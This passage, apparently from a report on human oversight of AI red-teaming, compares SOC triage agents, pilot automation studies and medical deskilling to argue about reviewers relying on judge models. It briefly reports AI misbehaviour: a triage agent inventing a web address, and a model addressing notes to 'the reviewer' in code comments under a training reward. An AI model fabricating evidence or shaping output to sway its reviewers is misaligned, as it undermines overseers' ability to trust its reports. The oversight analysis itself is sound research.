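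AI assistants came next, answering questions and drafting text but leaving the decision to the analyst. In *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that about 31% of these queries concerned understanding or writing commands and 22% concerned writing or editing text. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) notes that the analysts mostly wanted help making sense of evidence and seldom asked the model for high-stakes decisions. This use leaves interpretation with people and may improve it, since an analyst who asks what an obscure command does will probably learn something.

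Agents can decide as well as advise. IDC's *Who's watching the AI?* (2026) describes agents that close low-risk alerts and contain suspected intrusions by themselves, then notify a person. Vendors report high accuracy for these agents, but they measure it on their own data and nobody independent checks it. Much of the other use of AI in SOCs is informal. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 79% of SOCs used AI tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

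Defenders want agents to act partly because attackers have AI too. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before the fixes were in place. Organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

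By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The episode shows how little time defenders may have, though it doesn't prove that slow ones lose. A SOC that takes a day to read its alerts is poorly placed when a usable attack can appear within days of a fix, or sooner.

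### Time saved and accuracy gained

Many of the best-designed studies come from Microsoft, which sells the products it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave half of their participants access to the company's security assistant. All participants summarised an incident, analysed a script, wrote an incident report and worked through the steps of a response. Among people new to the profession, those with the assistant were 44% more accurate and 26% faster, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. Experienced analysts with the assistant were only 7% more accurate but still 22% faster, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*.

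The difference makes sense if the assistant mainly supplies knowledge that experienced analysts already have. These results measure what beginners can do with the assistant's help, and they could be just as good whether the beginners were learning from it or copying it.

Microsoft has also studied real operations. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, compared organisations that adopted the assistant with a control group over the same period. Three months after adoption, the average time to resolve an incident was 30% lower. They warn that they can't establish the cause. A company that buys an AI assistant may be making other improvements at the same time. Faster resolution also doesn't show that analysts resolved the incidents correctly.

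Accuracy figures for agents depend heavily on how many of the test cases are real attacks. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an investigation agent caught 97.1% of 475 real incidents and rejected 73.4% of 319 false alarms. The paper estimates that second-tier analysts usually catch 85 to 90% of real incidents and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms, although these are rough figures from operational data and not results on the same cases.

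About 60% of the benchmark's cases were real incidents. If a SOC received 10,000 alerts a day and only ten were real, an agent with the benchmark rates would catch nearly all ten but also escalate about 2,660 false alarms, or about 266 for each real intrusion. The number would probably be lower in practice, because everyday false alarms may be easier to reject than the benchmark's, but an agent that matches a human analyst on this measure still leaves people with many alerts to review.

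### What analysts changed in an agent's reports

Some of the most detailed field evidence comes from a university SOC staffed largely by students. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months there. Two researchers worked as analysts and built an agent that looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts a report. The agent can't change any system or close a ticket. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026.

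Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved the three analysts who used it most 30 to 50% of the time they spent on a ticket. The estimate relies on the analysts' memory of how long tickets took by hand, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent. One of them closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the agent and recalled needing about 15 without it.

In the agent's first four weeks, the analysts used it on only three tickets. Its findings were correct, but it presented them as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup. The researchers then had the agent's software attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Use rose sharply, because the language model couldn't invent a screenshot the way it could invent a sentence about a suspicious address. Developers who want people to check automated red-team results could learn from this, since the analysts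 became willing to rely on the reports once they were easy to check.

Analysts reused at least part of the agent's text on 98 of the 108 tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 72. The agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same rule, which detects a Cloudflare tunnel, a way of making a private computer reachable from the internet. Such a tunnel would be alarming in many companies, but the analysts knew that on this network it usually meant a student was running a personal project. The agent had no way to look that up.

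Nearly all of the analysts' changes favoured doing less. They removed the agent's recommended action on 34 tickets and never added one, and they deleted its statement of uncertainty on 26. Banstola and colleagues attribute much of this to local knowledge, probably rightly. But nobody independently checked the verdicts, and an analyst who was too quick to explain things away would leave a very similar record. Once the uncertainty is deleted, a later investigator will also see no sign of doubt in the report and have no reason to reopen it.

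The agent once named a suspicious web address that did not appear in the evidence. An analyst discovered the fabrication only by asking where the address had come from. Analysts sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, so they could have missed a similar fabrication on another ticket.

### When the agent clears an attack

SOC analysts have long admitted to missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts. *Humans and Automation* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) connects this to automation, since every new tool adds alerts, which raises the risk of complacency and automation bias. It proposes automating the handling of well-understood, less severe threats and leaving ambiguous ones to people. But the analysts' admissions could reflect either complacency or overload, and analysts may not welcome sharing the work with automation. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed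 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* and found that most favoured either fully human or fully automated handling, with little interest in anything in between.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a more direct test, also from Microsoft. In this trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent, and another saw its verdicts and reasons. A third group received the emails in the agent's order, with the suspected attacks first, but didn't know that an agent was involved.

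The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some. He changed the agent's verdict on malicious emails to "not malicious" and attached a plausible explanation taken from a similar harmless email. He also planted the opposite error, labelling harmless emails as malicious.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who were right without the agent | Analysts who were right after seeing the verdict |
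|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged an attack | 82% | 88% |
| Correctly cleared a harmless email | 65% | 86% |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | 52% | 46% |
| Wrongly cleared an attack | 83% | 54% |

The differences in the first and third rows could be due to chance. Analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdict when it flagged an email as malicious, and they spent more time on malicious emails than the control group did. They were much less careful about emails the agent had cleared. They missed 46% of the planted attacks with the agent's verdict, compared with 17% without it.

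They had reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and in each queue 19 out of 20 were. Seeing those verdicts led them to raise about four fewer false alarms and miss 0.29 more attacks per queue, or roughly one extra missed attack for every 14 false alarms avoided. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a missed attack does, which for phishing can range from none to the compromise of the whole network.

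Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the agent has cleared, since they will probably agree with it. Microsoft's product already works this way. He calculates that analysts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute under this arrangement, or 3.1 times as many if the agent made more errors and attacks were more common. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from the arrangement itself and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations. If the agent missed a fifth of attacks, the raw averages suggest that the SOC would catch 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for analysts working without the agent, though the difference isn't statistically significant.

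His results also support a different policy, in which a SOC could give analysts a random sample of cleared emails without revealing that the agent had cleared them. The analysts were good at spotting wrongly cleared attacks until they saw the verdict. This policy would take time and produce false alarms, because analysts working alone wrongly flagged about a third of the ordinary harmless emails. But it would let the SOC estimate what its agent misses, which it can't do if nobody opens the cleared emails.

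Practitioners seem aware of the danger. Among the 25 whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed, over-reliance ranked as the most serious of five risks, above invented information. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A manager said over-reliance develops when people skip one review because the tool has been working well, then skip another, until the model is making most of the decisions and nobody has noticed.

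### Gartner's forecast and the training problem

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicts that foundational security analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030. Pete Shoard, one of its analysts, explains why in Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025). He expects business leaders to push for automation to save money, training to rely less on practice on the job, and expertise to become concentrated in vendors and outsourcing firms. His account is plausible, but he cites no survey or test to support the 75% figure. He also doesn't define erosion, so it will be hard to tell in 2030 whether the prediction came true.

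The available data on SOC analysts supports the concern more than it supports the figure. One of Thurner and colleagues' participants feared a generation that could no longer work without language models, but he was predicting this and had not observed it. After about three months with the university's agent, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That shows reliance, which can lead to skill decay but is distinct from it. Researchers have measured lost skill in some other professions, which makes the forecast more plausible. A convincing test in a SOC would have the same analysts triage alerts unaided before and after a year of working with an agent.

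Even if experienced analysts keep their skills, the next generation may have trouble acquiring them. In *Why This is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform*, Kessel describes checking logs, validating alerts and doing basic investigations as the profession's traditional apprenticeship, and AI now handles these tasks. In *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, D’Hoinne and Shoard expect fewer entry-level jobs and therefore fewer people with the experience to fill senior ones. The prediction in their title is another Gartner forecast given without data.

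Managers at the university SOC gave the agent only to analysts with at least six months' experience, because beginners might not notice its errors. This protects the SOC and keeps beginners practising, but it works only while there is still triage for them to do by hand. A company that had fully automated first-tier work would have no analysts with that practice to draw on.

The counterargument is that people romanticise triage, and that AI removes the drudgery and leaves the work that teaches analysts. Analysts at the university spent most of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another, and only a small fraction of it exercising judgement. Alahmadi and colleagues describe a tedious process that can leave analysts burned out and desensitised to alarms, while some employers judge them by how many tickets they close. One user of the university's agent said it freed time to study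 tickets in more depth.

Some evidence also suggests that triage teaches less than its defenders assume. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases based on real alarms from their own workplace. The analysts correctly separated true alarms from false ones 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain the cases well. The study was small and didn't compare analysts who had done more triage with those who had done less. But it suggests that someone can become good at closing alerts without understanding them, much as a developer can fix a red-team finding without learning its cause.

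Repetition probably does teach analysts what is normal in their organisation. An analyst who has closed a dozen alerts about student tunnels knows what the next one is likely to be. But analysts may not need to gather the evidence by hand to learn this, since reading a dozen good reports might work as well. Thurner and colleagues also interviewed a security chief who said his company's new analysts became productive much faster when trained with an AI system that writes exercises matched to their level. Nobody has yet shown whether analysts who learn this way can later handle an unfamiliar attack. D'Hoinne and Shoard recommend regular manual verification as part of training, which would at least preserve some practice until there is evidence.

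### Target in 2013 and FireEye in 2020

In 2013, criminals installed malware on the network of the American retailer Target and stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. Target had recently bought a $1.6 million detection system from the security firm FireEye. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, the system detected the malware and Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function.

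Target said in a March 2014 statement that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up, although people often describe the alarm as ignored. If Target's account is accurate, people did interpret the alarm but reached the wrong answer, and a script would have done better.

Seven years later, FireEye itself made a much larger discovery from a much weaker signal. Kevin Mandia, then its chief executive, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2021 that security staff had noticed an employee with two phones registered to receive login codes. They called him, and he said he hadn't registered the second phone, which an intruder had added. FireEye traced the break-in to software from SolarWinds, whose network-management product thousands of organisations used. Hackers had hidden a back door in the product's updates, which customers had been installing since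 spring 2020. The victims included several US government departments.

Employees often register second phones for ordinary reasons, so this alert closely resembled a benign trigger. A triage agent that had learned from past cases might well have closed it, and would have been right to close almost every other alert like it. A phone call to the employee settled the question in minutes. An agent could now ask the same question automatically, but only if someone had decided that such alerts were worth checking with the employee.

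Target would have benefited from letting software act on a confident detection of known malware, while FireEye benefited from staff who followed up a small oddity. A SOC could reasonably do both. Neither case shows how often such follow-up uncovers an intrusion, because false alarms, such as a second phone that did belong to the employee, go unreported.

### How far a SOC resembles an AI red team

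A red team that relies on a judge model faces many of the same problems as a SOC that relies on a triage agent. Each has far more records than people can read, and the important ones are rare. In both, reviewers mainly see what the software has flagged. Bono's results suggest that showing reviewers a "harmless" verdict makes them worse at finding the exceptions, and that finding probably applies quite directly to AI red teams.

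The evidence on time saved applies less well to AI red-teaming. Alerts in a SOC repeat, which is why a single rule could account for 15 of the university's disagreements. An agent that learns the local explanation can therefore safely close many similar cases. An automated attacker, however, is useful because it finds inputs that the model hasn't seen. Retraining then changes the model, so past experience of what is normal may no longer apply.

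SOC analysts also usually investigate systems that people designed and can inspect. They can look up who owns a computer, read the rule that triggered an alert or phone an employee. Even familiar software can contain a hidden back door, as in FireEye's case, but once engineers had found that one, they could point to the code and remove it. Red-teamers can't inspect a model's intentions like this, and asking the model isn't a reliable substitute, as Anthropic learned when it accepted Claude's stated belief that the real internet was a simulation.

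SOC analysts mainly need to determine whether an alert indicates an attack, and they can usually close it once they have correctly ruled one out. A red-team finding is also evidence about what the model has learned, so it can be important even if the output did no harm. For example, Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, which was not an attack. A triage agent looking for attacks would probably have closed the case, and Anthropic would have continued training the model with the reward that had produced the habit.

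## Airline pilots and the psychology of supervising automation

Psychologists studied people who supervise automated systems long before companies put language models in security operations centers. Many of their subjects were pilots, because airlines automated early and a mistake in the cockpit can kill hundreds of people. On a modern airliner, a flight management computer follows the planned route, a flight director works out the control movements needed to stay on it, and an autopilot makes those movements. The pilots supervise these systems and take over when something goes wrong.

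### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation changes the job of the person left in charge. It is mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch and adjust a continuous process, but it takes some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. The operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, which is usually when the plant is hardest to control.

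Automation takes away operators' practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of watching, an experienced operator may be a beginner again. Diagnosis suffers as well, because people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

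Operators also lose their picture of what is happening now. Someone who controls a process by hand remembers conclusions about what it is doing and will probably do next, more than the readings. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge wrote that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has to act without that picture.

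Even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch for faults for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Some managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. A reviewer who signs off on a judge model's verdicts on answers in Faroese is in much the same position if the company chose the model because it reads Faroese better than the reviewer does.

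Some of these problems get worse as automation improves. Operators get very little practice when a system rarely fails, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

She drew on other people's experiments, and some of the results favoured automation. In one cockpit simulator, control was better with an autopilot than without one. In another study, pilots reported planning more deeply during an onboard emergency when the autopilot was on, presumably because it left them free to think. Her argument is about what people can still do when the machine fails, and automation can be a good idea even if she is right.

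### Steady automation and passive supervisors

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people check automation too little when it seems reliable. Forty people flew a simple simulation on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

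After about 20 minutes, people supervising an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people supervising one whose reliability varied. A judge model that makes errors at the same rate every day is closer to the constant routine, so people might check it less than one that is visibly erratic.

When people only had to monitor, the effect disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This is encouraging for a company that can afford reviewers with no other duties. But the sessions lasted only as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch attentively, and a red-team reviewer might wait weeks for a serious error.

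In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied how people resume a task after its automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to make or recommend decisions. When the program failed, people who had been leaving the decisions to it took longer to decide. Slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness, or knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information.

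That explanation matters for red-teaming because it doesn't depend on laziness. Even an analyst who carefully reads an AI agent's diagnosis is receiving an answer instead of working one out.

### From analysing to deciding

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a pattern they found in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They named it the lumberjack effect, after a saying about trees that the higher they are, the harder they fall. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the automation did more of the work within one stage of the sequence of acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, or if it extended to a later stage.

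The table gives average rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive number means the measure tended to rise as automation increased.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

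More automation therefore helped until it stopped working, and then it made things worse. The results were statistically significant, except for workload, which was borderline. The experiments varied considerably, and four of the 11 that measured awareness found no effect on it.

The trade-off looked sharpest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses a situation with automation that also chooses what to do. The degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. People seem to stay more aware of a situation when they choose the action themselves than when they only read an analysis. If this carries over to red-teaming, a company could let an AI agent propose the cause of a failure at fairly low risk, but would risk more by also letting it select the repair.

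However, the figure of −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, because the others did not test people after a breakdown. The breakdowns were also complete, so the automation stopped and people had to do the task themselves. When a judge model fails, it usually gives a wrong verdict and carries on, and the reviewer may never learn that they needed to take over. The Microsoft trial in which analysts missed phishing emails that an agent had cleared is a closer match to this kind of failure.

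Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about professionals. Only four of its 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and those four don't clearly show the pattern. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another, and made no difference in two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect.

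Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator, and in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* they report that it wasn't there. Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this test never failed. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the software that guided operators through their procedures kept working, and working software may well help people deal with a broken valve. They add that the operators' own ratings fit the predicted pattern, but accept that the trade-off's relevance to real workplaces is still an open question.

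The trade-off is fairly well supported for novices but uncertain for experts. Most of the red-teamers in the Chinese interviews were new to the work, and red-teamers with that little experience are probably closer to the novices.

### What 747 pilots could still do

Skill decay is easier to study in pilots than in most other professionals, because researchers can put them in a simulator and switch off the automation. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had lasted surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

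Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to computers. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether that has a similar effect. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, in a full simulator at NASA. An experimenter's accomplice sat in the other seat and carried out routine requests, but did not point out mistakes as a real copilot would.

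The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with the autopilot and flight director both off. They went off course on one of 48 assignments when flying the arrival at the airport entirely by hand. They also missed seven of 48 speed targets and five of 48 altitudes, compared with four speed targets and one altitude on autopilot, but the differences were not statistically significant.

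In one phase of flight, pilots made more errors with partial automation than with none. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets if they steered by hand with the automatic throttle on, compared with two of 32 if they controlled everything themselves. To explain similar errors during arrival, Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may not fully understand the automatic throttle when it works separately from the autopilot.

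The pilots did much worse at navigation. They had to follow a route using older radio beacons. All of them had learned to do this in training, but none had practised it since with the computer's route hidden. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 reached it, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read from the chart and said aloud. Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing.

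These pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they did not keep checking where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

The experimenters then disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults.

| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed off target or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
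|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault. When the fault was in the altimeter or the heading indicator, a correct reading was available elsewhere in the cockpit, but about a third of the pilots did not appear to look at it. All five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude. When no airspeed reading was reliable, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

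The aviation research bears most directly on interpretation when a pilot sees an odd reading and has to decide whether the aircraft or the altimeter is wrong. A red-teamer likewise has to decide whether the chatbot or the judge model is wrong. Someone who retrained the chatbot without asking a Faroese speaker about the flagged answer would be like a pilot who trusted a faulty altimeter. The fault is visible in both cases, and an extra check would show where it is.

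The study doesn't prove that automation weakened these skills. It had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, and its 16 pilots hadn't taken the same tests years earlier. Some may never have been good at diagnosing instrument faults. Skill decay is still a plausible explanation, because the contrast between hand-flying and thinking matches the 1971 experiment.

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Perhaps pilots keep their skills by following along with the computer and lose them by daydreaming. Weaker pilots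 may also daydream more, and 16 pilots are too few to test these explanations.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 had a similar airspeed failure over the Atlantic. The BEA, the French accident bureau, found that the plane's speed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the captain had already left two copilots at the controls, and their inputs destabilised the aircraft.

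The copilots of Air France Flight 447 took the aircraft outside the limits of controlled flight in less than a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but they did not recognise the stall or recover from it, and neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. All 228 people on board died. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

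The BEA described the danger as "a momentary but profound loss of comprehension", which left the crew unable to use the planned response (Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012)). Nobody had taught the copilots to fly manually at high altitude, so the crash fits Bainbridge's worry about later generations better than it fits skill decay, which it is often cited to illustrate. The automation had handled high-altitude flight so well that the gap in training stayed hidden until the autopilot disconnected.

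### Practice by hand

American flying rules have long treated mental skills as fading faster than manual ones. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thought, after six months.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now also recommends practice for airline pilots who fly constantly but seldom by hand. Its non-binding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. It makes every pilot responsible for knowing the aircraft's current and intended path, and for being fully able to fly it by hand. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that the FAA named loss of control in flight as one of the leading causes of accidents when it announced the draft.

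The FAA based its advice on studies of accidents and incidents in which crews had managed the flight path badly. Those studies are good evidence of a problem, but they don't show that occasional manual flying fixes it. In the 747 simulator study, recent hand-flying practice did not predict better performance on arrival or approach. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the three faults no better than the others. None of the pilots practised with radio beacons, so the study can't show whether practice would have helped with navigation.

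One explanation, from Casner and colleagues, is that refresher training rehearses a few familiar failures and does not prepare pilots for others. Bainbridge had warned three decades earlier that learning to recognise known faults does not teach people to deal with unknown ones, so training should concentrate on general strategies. A red team could easily make the same mistake if it kept its staff in practice by having them classify well-known jailbreaks.

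Casner and colleagues still recommend more practice at navigation and diagnosis, possibly on cheap computer-based simulators. They also suggest that pilots could follow the automation more actively, but question whether people can get much better at watching a system that rarely fails.

### Safer flying with rustier pilots

Airline flying became much safer in the decades when cockpits became more automated. This is the best reason to doubt that the loss of pilots' skills matters much. If automation prevents many ordinary accidents and contributes to a few strange ones, passengers are better off, and a pilot who is bad at navigating by radio beacon may never need to do it. An AI developer could make the same argument for a training loop that fixes thousands of weaknesses while the developer's staff understand fewer of them.

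The safety record can't show how much automation contributed, because engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and crew training also improved. The record is also partly due to work that people continued to do, including accident investigation. Investigators recovered Air France 447's flight recorders almost two years after the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Air France crash in Atlantic blames pilots, training* (2012), and the BEA spent another year on its final report. Its recommendations covered training for unexpected situations and for flying at the limits of the aircraft's abilities. The FAA's guidance also came from years of studying accidents.

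Airlines automated much of the flying, but people went on interpreting the failures, so aviation doesn't prove that a company can safely automate both its red-teaming and the interpretation of the results. Such a company could fairly answer that airliners crash rarely enough for experts to spend three years on one accident, while an automated attacker produces more findings in a night than anyone could investigate. The comparison therefore supports having people closely study a small number of serious findings, but it is weak evidence about the rest.

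Red-teamers have much more time than pilots to work out a problem. Bainbridge distinguished between processes that an operator can shut down cheaply and those, such as an aircraft in the air, that someone has to stabilise. A developer who doesn't understand a finding can usually delay the release. That may be expensive, but nobody has to diagnose the model in the 54 seconds of a stall warning. Bainbridge also concluded that people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". An analyst who has lost track of what the automated system has been doing can spend a day reading its records, which solves much of the problem.

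A day's reading won't replace years of experience, though, and pilots have an advantage over red-team analysts here. They know how an aircraft should behave, manuals describe most of its faults, and they can check one altimeter against another on the other side of the cockpit. Red-team analysts have no settled theory of why language models behave as they do, so they often have to devise a check before they can run it, as Anthropic's researchers did for the Mythos 5 incident. Much of what analysts know comes from diagnosing other failures, and little of it is in a manual for their successors.

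An airline can keep its pilots in practice by simulating faults that engineers already understand. A red team could build similar exercises from its old findings, but only from those whose causes someone has worked out.

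## Skill loss among doctors and programmers who use AI

A red-team analyst who works with AI every day may misdiagnose a failure because they have lost the skill, because they never learned it, or because they have the skill but accepted a wrong answer from the AI. People call all of these "deskilling", but the remedies differ. Practice can restore a lost skill, while someone who never had it needs teaching. An analyst who defers to the AI may do well if they form their own answer before seeing the AI's.

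### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor works. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that the software raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

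Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who are used to AI perform without it. Four Polish centres had installed AI software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

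Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and their total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors looked. The patients were also slightly younger, and adenomas are much less common in people under 60. Adjusting for age group and sex made almost no difference to the result, but the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which could partly be a return to normal after a lucky period.

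In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted procedures, also lower than the 28.4% before the AI arrived, although this difference could be due to chance. The patients or the workload may have changed in ways that the adjustment missed, or the doctors may have searched so much less carefully that the AI didn't make up for it. Because unaided detection fell, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already lowered.

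### When Norwegian doctors stopped using AI

A Norwegian trial followed doctors after they stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often they found a polyp they judged to be at least 5 mm across. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

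| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. For the experienced doctors, the results make a lasting loss as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with an estimate of 0.69 in the Polish study. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths. The trial provides weaker evidence about the less experienced doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the group had gained about 17 months of experience since the first phase, which could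 have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, which seems more likely than a lasting loss, if the AI caused the drop at all. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years, but it is long enough to get used to waiting for the software to point things out. The 747 pilots who struggled with radio beacons had gone much longer without practice.

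### Learning a new tool with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers that tested whether AI stops people from learning in the first place. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through an Anthropic fellowship. None of the programmers had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and they had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. All had instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

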